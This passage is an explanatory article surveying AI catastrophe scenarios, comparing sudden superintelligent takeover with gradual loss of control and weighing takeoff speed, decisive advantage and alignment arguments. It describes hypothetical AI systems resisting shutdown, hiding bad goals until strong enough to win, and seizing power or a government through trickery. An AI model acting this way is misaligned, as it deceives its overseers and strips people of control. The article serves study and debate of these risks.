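# AI Risk Scenarios, from a Sudden Superintelligence to a Gradual Loss of Control

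## What distinguishes one AI risk scenario from another

An AI risk scenario is an account of how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe for humanity. Researchers try to set out the steps because the claim that AI might cause human extinction is hard to test or act on by itself. In the best-known scenario, a single machine becomes far more intelligent than any person and seizes control before anyone can respond. In others, ordinary AI systems take on people's work and decisions over many years, and people realize late, or never, that they no longer control events.

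Most of these accounts centre on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to economies, states and cultures, which it calls aligned to the extent that they satisfy human preferences. The wider usage matters because each AI system in an economy could do exactly what its owner asks while the economy as a whole stops serving people, and checking only the individual systems would not reveal the problem.

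An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions about the future. By this definition, a takeover need not be violent or even noticed. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential catastrophe as the extreme end of a wider class of catastrophic risks, which includes events that kill several million people or severely disrupt the world's social and political order. A war that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered.

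Lawmakers and AI companies have also adopted the term "loss of control", but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed its definitions and found no consensus. Some definitions require a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people could regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining it. The playbook proposes a scale that runs from a deviation that people contain fairly easily, through a bounded loss that they contain at great cost, to a strict loss as severe and permanent as extinction. The scale omits human disempowerment,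 one of the main risk scenarios, because its nature is uncertain.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this literature seldom defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Control comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. For example, a household can lose control of its finances while its country keeps control of the currency. The definition also implies that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption can cause the loss by itself.

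The remaining terms describe how fast AI advances and how many AI systems or projects hold power. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. An intelligence explosion occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI, causing progress to accelerate. A world is unipolar if one AI system or project dominates it, and multipolar if several hold comparable power. A system or project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to dominate the world against all opposition.

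### Several questions on one scale

Writers often order the scenarios from gradual to sudden, which is convenient but combines several questions into one. Chin rates sudden and gradual loss of control on seven dimensions. In these ratings, sudden loss is the work of a single AI agent that acts competently through a direct chain of cause and effect, while gradual loss is unintentional, spread over many agents and full of feedback between them.

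Chin's own historical parallel for the gradual case suggests that those properties do not always occur together, so a single line is not enough to place every scenario. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices lost almost $1 trillion of market value and then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. A single large sell order had set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Traders had moved the market over to such algorithms gradually, over years, but the collapse took minutes. Many programs took part, and none of them aimed at a crash.

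Other authors already separate some of these questions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists how quickly people lose control separately from whether the AI system works against them. A small table on a personal wiki, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, also separates questions about takeoff. It lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, but not a sudden leap by one project or a single winner. It lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting a single winner without such a leap.

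### Five questions

In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven published AI takeover scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart.

The first distinction is whether AI capability jumps, improving over a very short period much faster than past progress would suggest. This describes only the technology, not how society responds to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that steady technical progress could still bring abrupt social breaks, because people react to what they expect AI to become. A bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will, whatever its books show. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence might provoke serious conflict before any such system exists.

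Their next variable is whether one system takes over or many. The last is what goals the systems have. Clarke and Martin divide these cases using a distinction from alignment research. Developers train an AI system with an objective function, a formula that scores its behaviour. If the formula rewards the wrong thing, as when it rewards a policing system for lowering the number of *reported* crimes, the system is outer misaligned. If the system learns a goal in training that differs from the formula, it is inner misaligned. This can happen because influence and resources help with many tasks, so a system that pursues influence for its own sake may score as well in training as one that pursues what the formula rewards.

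The distinction may make little practical difference for a lone superintelligence, since either sort of misaligned system would seek power and be able to take it. In slower scenarios, it affects when the point of no return comes. A system that pursues good-looking measurements has to keep them looking good while it gains power, which takes more sophistication than just making sure that people cannot take control back. Clarke and Martin therefore expect the point of no return to come later, other things equal, the closer the systems' goals are to what people want.

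All seven of their stories concern takeovers by capable, goal-directed systems. Researchers now also discuss scenarios without such a takeover, and two further questions help distinguish these.

One difference between scenarios is whether any AI seizes power deliberately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report as calling loss of control active when AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive when people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust it. An AI system that people have already put in charge of factories, payments and drones can be much less capable than one that starts with nothing and has to defeat everyone. The 2026 paper covers only power-seeking systems, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover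 from than one that is merely unpredictable. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how hard passive loss would be to reverse. People might struggle just as much to take a role back from a well-behaved system on which their food supply depends.

Scenarios also differ in when the outcome becomes irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord takes an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord and disagrees, arguing that smaller harms, none of them existential alone, could accumulate past a critical threshold. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubts that there has to be a distinct moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. A plan to wait for a clear alarm before acting depends on Ord being closer to the truth.

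Five scenarios recur in the literature. In single-system takeover, one misaligned AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and seizes control. In correlated failure, many deployed, influence-seeking AI systems turn against people at about the same time. In proxy failure, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people value, and the world drifts away from the values themselves. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence because economies, states and cultures no longer depend on them. In accumulative collapse, smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse permanently.

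| Scenario | Does capability jump? | One system or many? | What goals do the systems have? | Does any AI seize power deliberately? | When is the outcome irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system takeover | Yes | One | Any goal people would reject, through outer or inner misalignment | Yes | Once the system has gone through an intelligence explosion |
| Correlated failure | No | Many | Goals that arose in training and that influence serves (inner misalignment) | Yes | In a crisis, when too many systems fail or defect for people to recover |
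| Proxy failure | No | Many | Measurable targets such as profit or reported crime (outer misalignment) | Not at first: people hand power over | At no clear moment |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Many, along with the institutions that use them | Possibly just what their owners ask for | No | At no clear moment, as people lose the economic and political weight to reverse it |
| Accumulative collapse | No | Many, along with people who misuse them | No particular goal | Not necessarily | At a threshold, when a further shock sets off the collapse |

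These entries describe the standard version of each scenario, and some could change. Christiano expects that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. That would change the answer about speed and perhaps the one about number, but not the one about goals. The entry on deliberate seizure under proxy failure could also change. A commenter on Christiano's post complained that its wording leads people to picture a future without robot armies. The commenter pointed out that if the only effective armies are robotic by then, systems with badly chosen goals could use force to keep power that people had given them willingly.

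### Sudden does not mean single

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, classifies takeoffs as slow or fast and as unipolar or multipolar, and writes a story for each of the two multipolar cases. In Clarke and Martin's summary of the fast case, the "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months and no single system ends up in charge.

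The speed of a takeoff affects how many AI systems remain competitive, but doesn't determine it. Several can remain competitive only if the takeoff is slow enough for others to copy or buy the breakthrough before its first owner gets too far ahead. A faster takeoff would probably speed up AI research more than the sharing of results, which still depends on companies and people. A fast takeoff therefore makes a single winner more likely, though how much more likely is very uncertain.

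A single winner can also emerge without a sudden jump in capability. In one of Kokotajlo's stories, many AI systems spread through the economy while progress is quick but smooth. Then one of them acquires more computing hardware, puts more time and money into improving itself, and pulls ahead until nobody can oppose it. By then the world is already very different from today's, which is the main contrast with the classic story of a lone superintelligence.

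### Ten thousand copies of one model

Of the five questions, the number of systems is harder to answer than it looks because of the way companies run AI. A company might run 10,000 copies of one model, with some writing software, some answering customers and some negotiating with suppliers. These could be counted as one AI system or as 10,000.

The argument for counting 10,000 copies of a model as one AI is that they share weights and goals. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds to its input. Copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, so they also share any flaws. If training has left the model with an unwanted goal, every copy has it, and a company that finds the goal by testing one copy learns that the other 9,999 have it too.

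The case for counting a model's copies as many AIs rests on everything outside the weights. Each copy has its own task, memory and opportunities. Stix and colleagues analyse opportunities by where a company deploys a system, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. A copy that answers customers and a copy that signs contracts differ in all three. For example, a copy without access to the company's bank account cannot empty it, whatever its goals.

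Shared weights do not guarantee shared goals. If every copy aims to raise the company's output, all 10,000 have the same goal, and any of them could give way to another without setting back that goal. But if each copy aims to succeed at its own task, or to keep itself running, their goals conflict. For example, a copy that buys steel for one firm seeks a lower price than a copy that sells it for another.

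Clarke and Martin list two secondary variables, how similar the systems are and whether they coordinate or fight. They expect the point of no return to come sooner if the systems happen to learn similar objectives or cooperate well, because systems that pool their resources can each be weaker and still prevail. In Chin and colleagues' account of control, a collection of minds can even be one entity, as long as it has some way of deciding on goals. Chin chose the Chilean coup of 1973 as the precedent for sudden loss of control to a single agent. The army counts as one actor in that comparison because its thousands of members, despite having separate tasks and memories, followed a common plan.

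The 10,000 copies are one system to the extent that they have the same goal and can act on it together, either by passing messages or by recognising the same opportunity independently. Where they cannot act together, they are many systems with a common weakness, and the company should worry more about correlated failure than about a single-system takeover. Most real deployments would presumably fall in between.

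The number of AI systems can also change during a scenario, for example from many to one. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that AI systems could merge their goals and become clones of each other, which would spare AI-run companies the coordination costs of human firms. Some countries might forbid such mergers. Others might allow them for competitive advantage until one AI controlled the whole national economy, gained a decisive advantage and turned on the rest of humanity.

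### Where catastrophe shades into ordinary change

One reader objected that Clarke and Martin's classification lists only disasters, and so obscures the gradual range of outcomes between them and ordinary economic life. The reader argued that AI systems in a market get ahead by selling services others will pay for, which teaches them to cooperate. People once feared that Standard Oil, AT&T, IBM and the A&P grocery stores would end up owning everything. The reader believed that competition and innovation usually prevented this, with little help from governments.

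The reply conceded part of this. In the mildest of the seven stories, people have perhaps an even chance of surviving, though mostly without power, and something like modern civilisation might continue. But even if the boundaries between scenarios are blurred, the outcomes may still fall into two groups, one in which people keep control of the future and one in which they increasingly lose it. The comparison with old monopolies also overlooks that the new actors are not human and seek power. The reply also accepted that the reader's picture could turn out well, since a world of many AI systems could stay good for people indefinitely if developers can keep correcting misbehaviour with incremental fixes, however capable the systems become.

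The claim about two groups is a conjecture, and it depends on whether losing some control makes it easier to lose more. Kulveit and colleagues think it does, because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion to favour further replacement. Jedlička replies that they and Kasirzadeh count only this reinforcing feedback, and depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If reinforcement dominates, the middle ground is a stage on the way to losing control, but strong enough opposition could keep a society there for a long time, richer than today but with less say over its own economy. Kulveit and colleagues call that condition relative disempowerment, and count it as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls.

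## One superintelligence that takes over suddenly

The scenario in which a single machine seizes control comes mainly from two writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field, developed much of it in essays from the 2000s onwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its most systematic form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

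1. AI capability rises very fast once it reaches about human level.
2. The first system to make this rise gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Almost any goal can go with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most goals give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
5. A system whose goals conflict with people's behaves well until it is strong enough to win (the treacherous turn).
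6. So there is no second try. If the first system able to take over has the wrong goals, nobody will be in a position to correct them.

Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine isn't hostile to people, but it resists shutdown because it can't make paperclips while it is off, and it eventually turns the Earth, including people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The story illustrates premises 3 and 4, since a highly intelligent machine pursues a trivial goal, and that goal leads it to protect itself and seize resources. But the story assumes premises 1 and 2, because the machine can already overcome all opposition. It also assumes that somebody built a machine with an unlimited goal and no competing goals. A machine that wanted only a thousand paperclips by a set date would have much less reason to seize the planet's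 resources.

### Speed without a jump

Many critics accept that AI may advance quickly but doubt that it will do so in one sudden jump. A forum post, *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, collects several of their objections ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion). One comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, rather than the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered.

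A defender can reply that months might be fast enough, since governments often take longer than that to pass a law. A system could also become more dangerous without becoming more intelligent. One commenter on the post imagined developers giving a chatbot long-term memory and letting it run continuously, so that it begins to pursue goals overnight even though its abilities haven't changed. The post's author answered that the argument works only if such a change is highly probable, and that AI systems still rely on people to maintain their data centres. How much AI can speed up AI research is a separate empirical question, but the other premises can be examined whatever the answer is.

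### Can one project pull ahead?

The usual objection to premise 2 is that technology spreads. To dominate the world, one project would apparently have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, while rivals copied its discoveries and formed alliances against it.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered whether a single project could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance at 30% or more.

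Kokotajlo started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He concluded that on several occasions in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

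The leader would not have to out-innovate the rest of the world to gain such a lead. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus whatever it has found and kept secret, so the one with the most secret discoveries is ahead of all the others, even if it makes only a small share of the world's discoveries. Secrets do leak. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much harder to seal than a company. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not build a bomb until four years after the United States.

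Kokotajlo also considered a coalition whose members share research with each other and exclude the leader. He thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking to each other. Even if it succeeded, the coalition would itself be a project that could gain the decisive advantage.

His sketch of how events might go contains a mistake. The leading company starts a year ahead, and leaks cut its lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Six months at 10 to 100 times that pace is only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below or barely above the 30 years that his history requires.

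He later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, and that his original argument was wrong.

### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, so that B needs three months to reach the point where A is today. Before AI begins to do the research, each company makes one month's worth of progress per month.

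Suppose first that only A's research speeds up, by a factor of ten. Over the next three months, A makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace and B makes three. A started three months ahead, so B would now need 30 months to reach A's position. After a full year, A's lead would be 111 months, or more than nine years.

Now suppose everyone's research speeds up tenfold on the same day. Three months later, both companies have made 30 months' worth of progress, and A is still ahead by the same amount of research, which used to take three months. But B can now do that research in about nine days, so A has lost nearly all of its lead in time.

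Kokotajlo's review describes a case in between and compares it to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Similarly, B might speed up only when it reaches the point where A did, three months later. A would then be 30 months' worth of progress ahead, and B would need three months to cover it.

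| Whose research speeds up tenfold? | A's lead after three months, in progress at the old pace | Time B then needs to reach A's position |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 30 months' worth | 30 months |
| A's at once, B's when it reaches the same point | 30 months' worth | 3 months |
| Everyone's at once | 3 months' worth | About 9 days |

The most realistic row depends on where the leader's ideas come from. The review compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars along. If the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

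In his review, Kokotajlo still thought that a single company could win, and that one doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to do so. He imagined such a company, already under the control of its own AI systems, capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than fighting the United States. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not agree that a company could.

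A commenter on the review expected research to speed up more than spying, leaks and other ways of spreading results, which would let a company keep more of its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the wind.

The size of the lead needed for a takeover is also unclear. Another reader asked whether power depends on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time, and Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this. The question matters most in the middle row of the table, where A is far ahead in ideas but only three months ahead in time. A better weapon takes time to build, while a new way of breaking into computers works almost at once. One commenter suggested as an upper limit that an AI with more than half of the world's economic output could probably win by military force alone. The lower limit could be much smaller, since the conquistadors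 overthrew empires with a modest technological lead.

### What the public rankings show

An index from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gives some indication of how far ahead the leaders are today. It combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

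Followers are also close behind. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures are weaker evidence against premise 2 than they seem, because the index ranks models and the argument is about whoever controls them. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was displaced by OpenAI's o1, which led for another 98, so the company was in front for 194 days. The count also treats any increase as a change of leader, even one too small to be meaningful. In the mid-2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error several points wide.

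A public ranking can also leave out the strongest models. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch suspects that AI found many of them. If a company kept its best model secret, as in Kokotajlo's story, outsiders might think it was roughly level with several rivals.

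The overall index also averages over many skills, and some, such as hacking, matter far more to a takeover than others. In hacking, the best open model is six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Another problem is that "lag" can mean two things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. Published gaps usually measure the first, because the second requires a forecast, but premise 2 depends on the second. In the first two rows of the table, A passed B's current position three months ago, so a published ranking would show a three-month lag in both. But B needs another three months to reach A's current position in one case and 30 months in the other.

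Telling those cases apart requires knowing how fast each company can do research from now on. Computing power is a rough guide, since a company with more of it can run more AIs that do research. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). So a company whose models are a few months behind may be much further behind in its capacity to improve them.

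The gap is somewhat wider between countries, which are the contenders Christiano takes seriously. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Seven months is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but it would count as a decisive lead only if it stayed at seven months while progress sped up, and if the American companies acted together.

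Judging by the public figures, several companies would probably enter a period of rapid progress within months of each other. Whether one of them then wins depends on how much of the speed-up stays inside that company, and a ranking of released models is very weak evidence of that.

### Which goals would it have?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding the means to an end. If he is right, a machine clever enough to outwit everybody would not necessarily be wise enough to treat people well. The thesis is only about what is possible. In some stronger versions of the argument, very few of the goals a superintelligence could have leave room for human beings, so a good outcome would take luck.

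Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, disputes that further step in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He argues that counting the possible designs does not predict which ones people will build. Nearly every way of assembling an airliner's parts would produce something that cannot fly, but this is no reason to avoid flying, because engineers do not pick designs at random. AI developers do not either, since they test their systems as they go, and a system that ignores what its users want is hard to sell.

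The objection doesn't refute orthogonality, but it means that orthogonality alone can't support the conclusion. Proponents also have to show that the designs people actually choose tend to have bad goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to show this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the current statement of the argument. They argue that companies grow an AI system by training it rather than writing its goals line by line, which leaves room for inner misalignment.

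An engineer can inspect a wing and calculate the load at which it will break, but no one can read a model's goals from its weights with similar confidence, which weakens the comparison with airliners. The counting argument gives a reason to expect some mismatch between what developers want and what they get. It doesn't establish how large the mismatch would be or whether it would be fatal, so it can't justify near-certainty about either.

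### Would seeking power be worth it?

Premise 4 seems hard to deny. A system can't do much for any goal once it is switched off, and money and computers help with nearly everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that having some reason to seek power is not enough to make a system attempt a takeover, since people have such reasons too and most never attempt a coup.

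He lists the other conditions that must hold. The system must make plans and carry them out, and seizing power must be among the plans it considers. It must care about what happens in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to steal extra computers, even if they would help a lot. The system must also judge seizing power to be better than its best alternative.

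Carlsmith explains the last condition with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does she will spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how content she is with her job. One way to write this down is that she steals if

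*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

where *p* is her chance of success, *A* is how much she values the prize, *I* is how much she dislikes what she must do to get it, *F* is how much she dislikes failing, and *S* is the value of carrying on as normal.

Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 2, *F* is 20 and *S* is 1. With an even chance of success, the left side is −6, and she stays honest. With a 99% chance, it is about 7.7, and she steals, even though her character is the same.

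A superintelligence that could easily take over the world would resemble the employee with the 99% chance. It would have little to fear from failure, and it would have so many routes to power that it could probably find one that avoided whatever it was reluctant to do, so *I* would shrink as well. Its decision would then depend on whether it preferred having the world to not having it, and a very weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to produce that preference.

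Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 2 more than it first appears. If a system has no overwhelming advantage, its developers can change both sides of the inequality. They can make success less likely and failure worse for the system, and they can also train it to dislike deceit. Societies prevent crime similarly, with locks and police and by teaching children that stealing is wrong.

Despite this gap in the classic argument, Carlsmith still takes the danger seriously. Companies want AI systems that can run a business or help it grow over five years, and such systems would have most of the planning ability and long-term concern that power-seeking requires. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent could gain an overwhelming advantage, especially in a fast takeoff, though he thinks people may well be able to prevent it. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader situation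 in which people stay in charge only because their AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrain them succeed. This situation could arise without a single dominant system.

### Good behaviour as evidence

The treacherous turn is meant to explain why nobody would notice the problem in time. Developers will retrain or shut down a weak system if it reveals that its goals differ from theirs. A system that understands this has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. Developers therefore learn little from its good behaviour in tests, because a system that shares people's goals would behave the same way.

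However, if capability rises gradually, some systems will have bad goals before they can hide them well, and developers will catch their clumsy attempts at deception. Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 1, because a system would skip this clumsy stage only if it jumped from harmless to expert.

Catching an early AI system that deceives people may not help much. Developers can train it on examples of its own lies, but this may teach it either to be honest or to avoid the kinds of lies they detect, and both would improve its test results. A company might also keep selling a system that occasionally misbehaves, because it is still useful. One commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argued that the most important thing to know is how a system would act if it could really take over, and that developers would struggle to stage that opportunity convincingly for a system intelligent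 enough to exploit it.

The post's author objected that all of this assumes scheming, since a system can't hide a malign intention it does not have. That is correct. Premise 5 explains why people might fail to find bad goals if they were there, but it gives no reason to expect them. Gradual progress would probably produce warnings, and the disagreement is about whether developers would fix the underlying problem or only its visible signs.

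### Is there really only one try?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the conclusion of the older argument but relies less on a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people would fail to align superintelligence even if progress were gradual, and that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky about this, interprets the gap as the crucial change from AI systems that can't take over to those that can. However slowly capability grows, at some point a takeover becomes possible for the first time, and everything developers have learned until then comes from systems that couldn't take over.

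Several reviewers believe that the two authors still assume a sudden jump without saying so. Scott Alexander, a blogger, thinks they imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He says he has argued with them and does not really understand why they think this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks they implicitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything before it. Clara Collier, an editor, argues that having only one try matters only if today's systems are so unlike future ones that present work on them is irrelevant. She writes that most people who work on the problem expect enough continuity for that work to be useful.

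In his response to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a first critical try, but it comes after years of practice and assisting other surgeons.

MacAskill describes how people could use the time before the critical try to work up to aligning a strong superintelligence. They could first align a system slightly less capable than a person, work with it to align one about as capable as a person, and then work with both to align the next. Each step is small, and the workforce grows at each one. The plan is weakest at the first step. If the first system is already deceiving its developers, they will be relying on its help to check its successors. The plan could also fail if each system is only slightly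 less trustworthy than the one before and nobody notices the drift.

A related argument holds that alignment only has to be good enough, like car safety, which no one has ever "solved" but engineers improve year after year. But people survive car crashes, investigate them, and build better cars. After an AI takeover, no one would be able to do that, so developers would have to know in advance what counts as good enough.

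A commenter on the same post offered a better comparison for Yudkowsky's side, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A rubber seal in one of the boosters became too cold to hold back hot gas, and the shuttle broke apart. A seal either holds or fails, so steady improvement elsewhere in the shuttle did not protect it. But the history also supports Christiano, because there was evidence of the flaw before the sudden disaster. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and engineers had warned against launching in the cold.

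Shlegeris's question therefore seems the right one to ask about AI: when a strong model behaves in a strange new way, would researchers have seen the same behaviour in weaker models if they had looked harder? If the answer is usually yes, experience with weak systems is a reasonable guide to strong ones, and the single try resembles a surgeon's first operation. If important failures regularly appear with no trace in weaker models, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much stronger.

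None of these replies justifies the certainty in the book's title. The post notes that doom is near-certain only if every premise is well above 90% likely. Five independent premises at 90% each have a combined probability of 59%, and it takes 99% each to reach 95%. But the premises are not independent. A fast enough rise in capability makes a decisive lead more likely, which makes seizing power more attractive and leaves less time for clumsy attempts at deception to appear. A slow rise weakens all the premises together.

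## How fast AI could improve AI

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published the argument behind most later accounts of an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

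The conclusion does not necessarily follow, because improvements also get harder to find as earlier machines use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a machine able to do all AI research might not cause an explosion, if ideas run short or some other part of the research slows down the rest. Good's loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term inconsistently. According to a note from METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, some writers mean any help that AI gives to AI research, and others mean only a loop strong enough to make progress accelerate.

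### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated Good's idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own code feeds its gains back into the process that produced them. He expected such a loop to either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. He also argued from evolution that, because chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with people, a fairly small change in the brain seems to have made an enormous difference in ability.

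Hanson expected fast growth too. The human economy had sped up abruptly with farming and again with industry, and he thought machine intelligence might bring another such change, after which the world economy would double in weeks. But he expected many firms to share in that growth, rather than one small team outgrowing everyone else. In his view, a capable AI needs a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, most of which developers can buy, copy or trade for.

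They disagreed mainly about whether growth would stay inside one project. If Hanson was right that it would not, many systems failing together would be a greater worry than a single system taking over, even in a very fast takeoff.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks) notes that evolution was not selecting for skill at physics or engineering. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test their systems on useful work, so they are more likely to build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first. People may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to much better individual brains.

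### Fast progress and sudden jumps

A technology can improve very fast without a sudden jump. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs rose in one step by a little more than five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years are rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five across all the technologies it examined. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of why jumps happen, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, and an incomplete bomb is of little use.

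Each step of an intelligence explosion would be only a little faster than the one before, so it would not strictly be a jump, though it might look like one from outside. AI Impacts was sceptical that an explosion would happen, arguing that feedback loops are common but hardly ever grow strong enough to dominate the world.

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow rather than fast if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows about 3% a year and takes over 20 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should come after somewhat less powerful AI that already transforms the economy.

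A slow takeoff in this sense leaves time for the scenarios that involve many AI systems. Companies would hand factories, banks and armies to AI over several years, before any system became overwhelmingly capable. In a fast takeoff, a system could become strong enough to seize power while people still ran nearly everything.

The test measures the economy, but AI could change much faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad skills that raise economic output. An AI company could make years of software progress in months while hospitals, ports and building firms changed little. World output might then not go through a four-year doubling in advance, even if AI capability had risen smoothly.

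### How long each doubling takes

A simple model shows what decides whether Good's loop speeds up. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computer chips. Let *R* be all the research that anyone has done so far. The model assumes that

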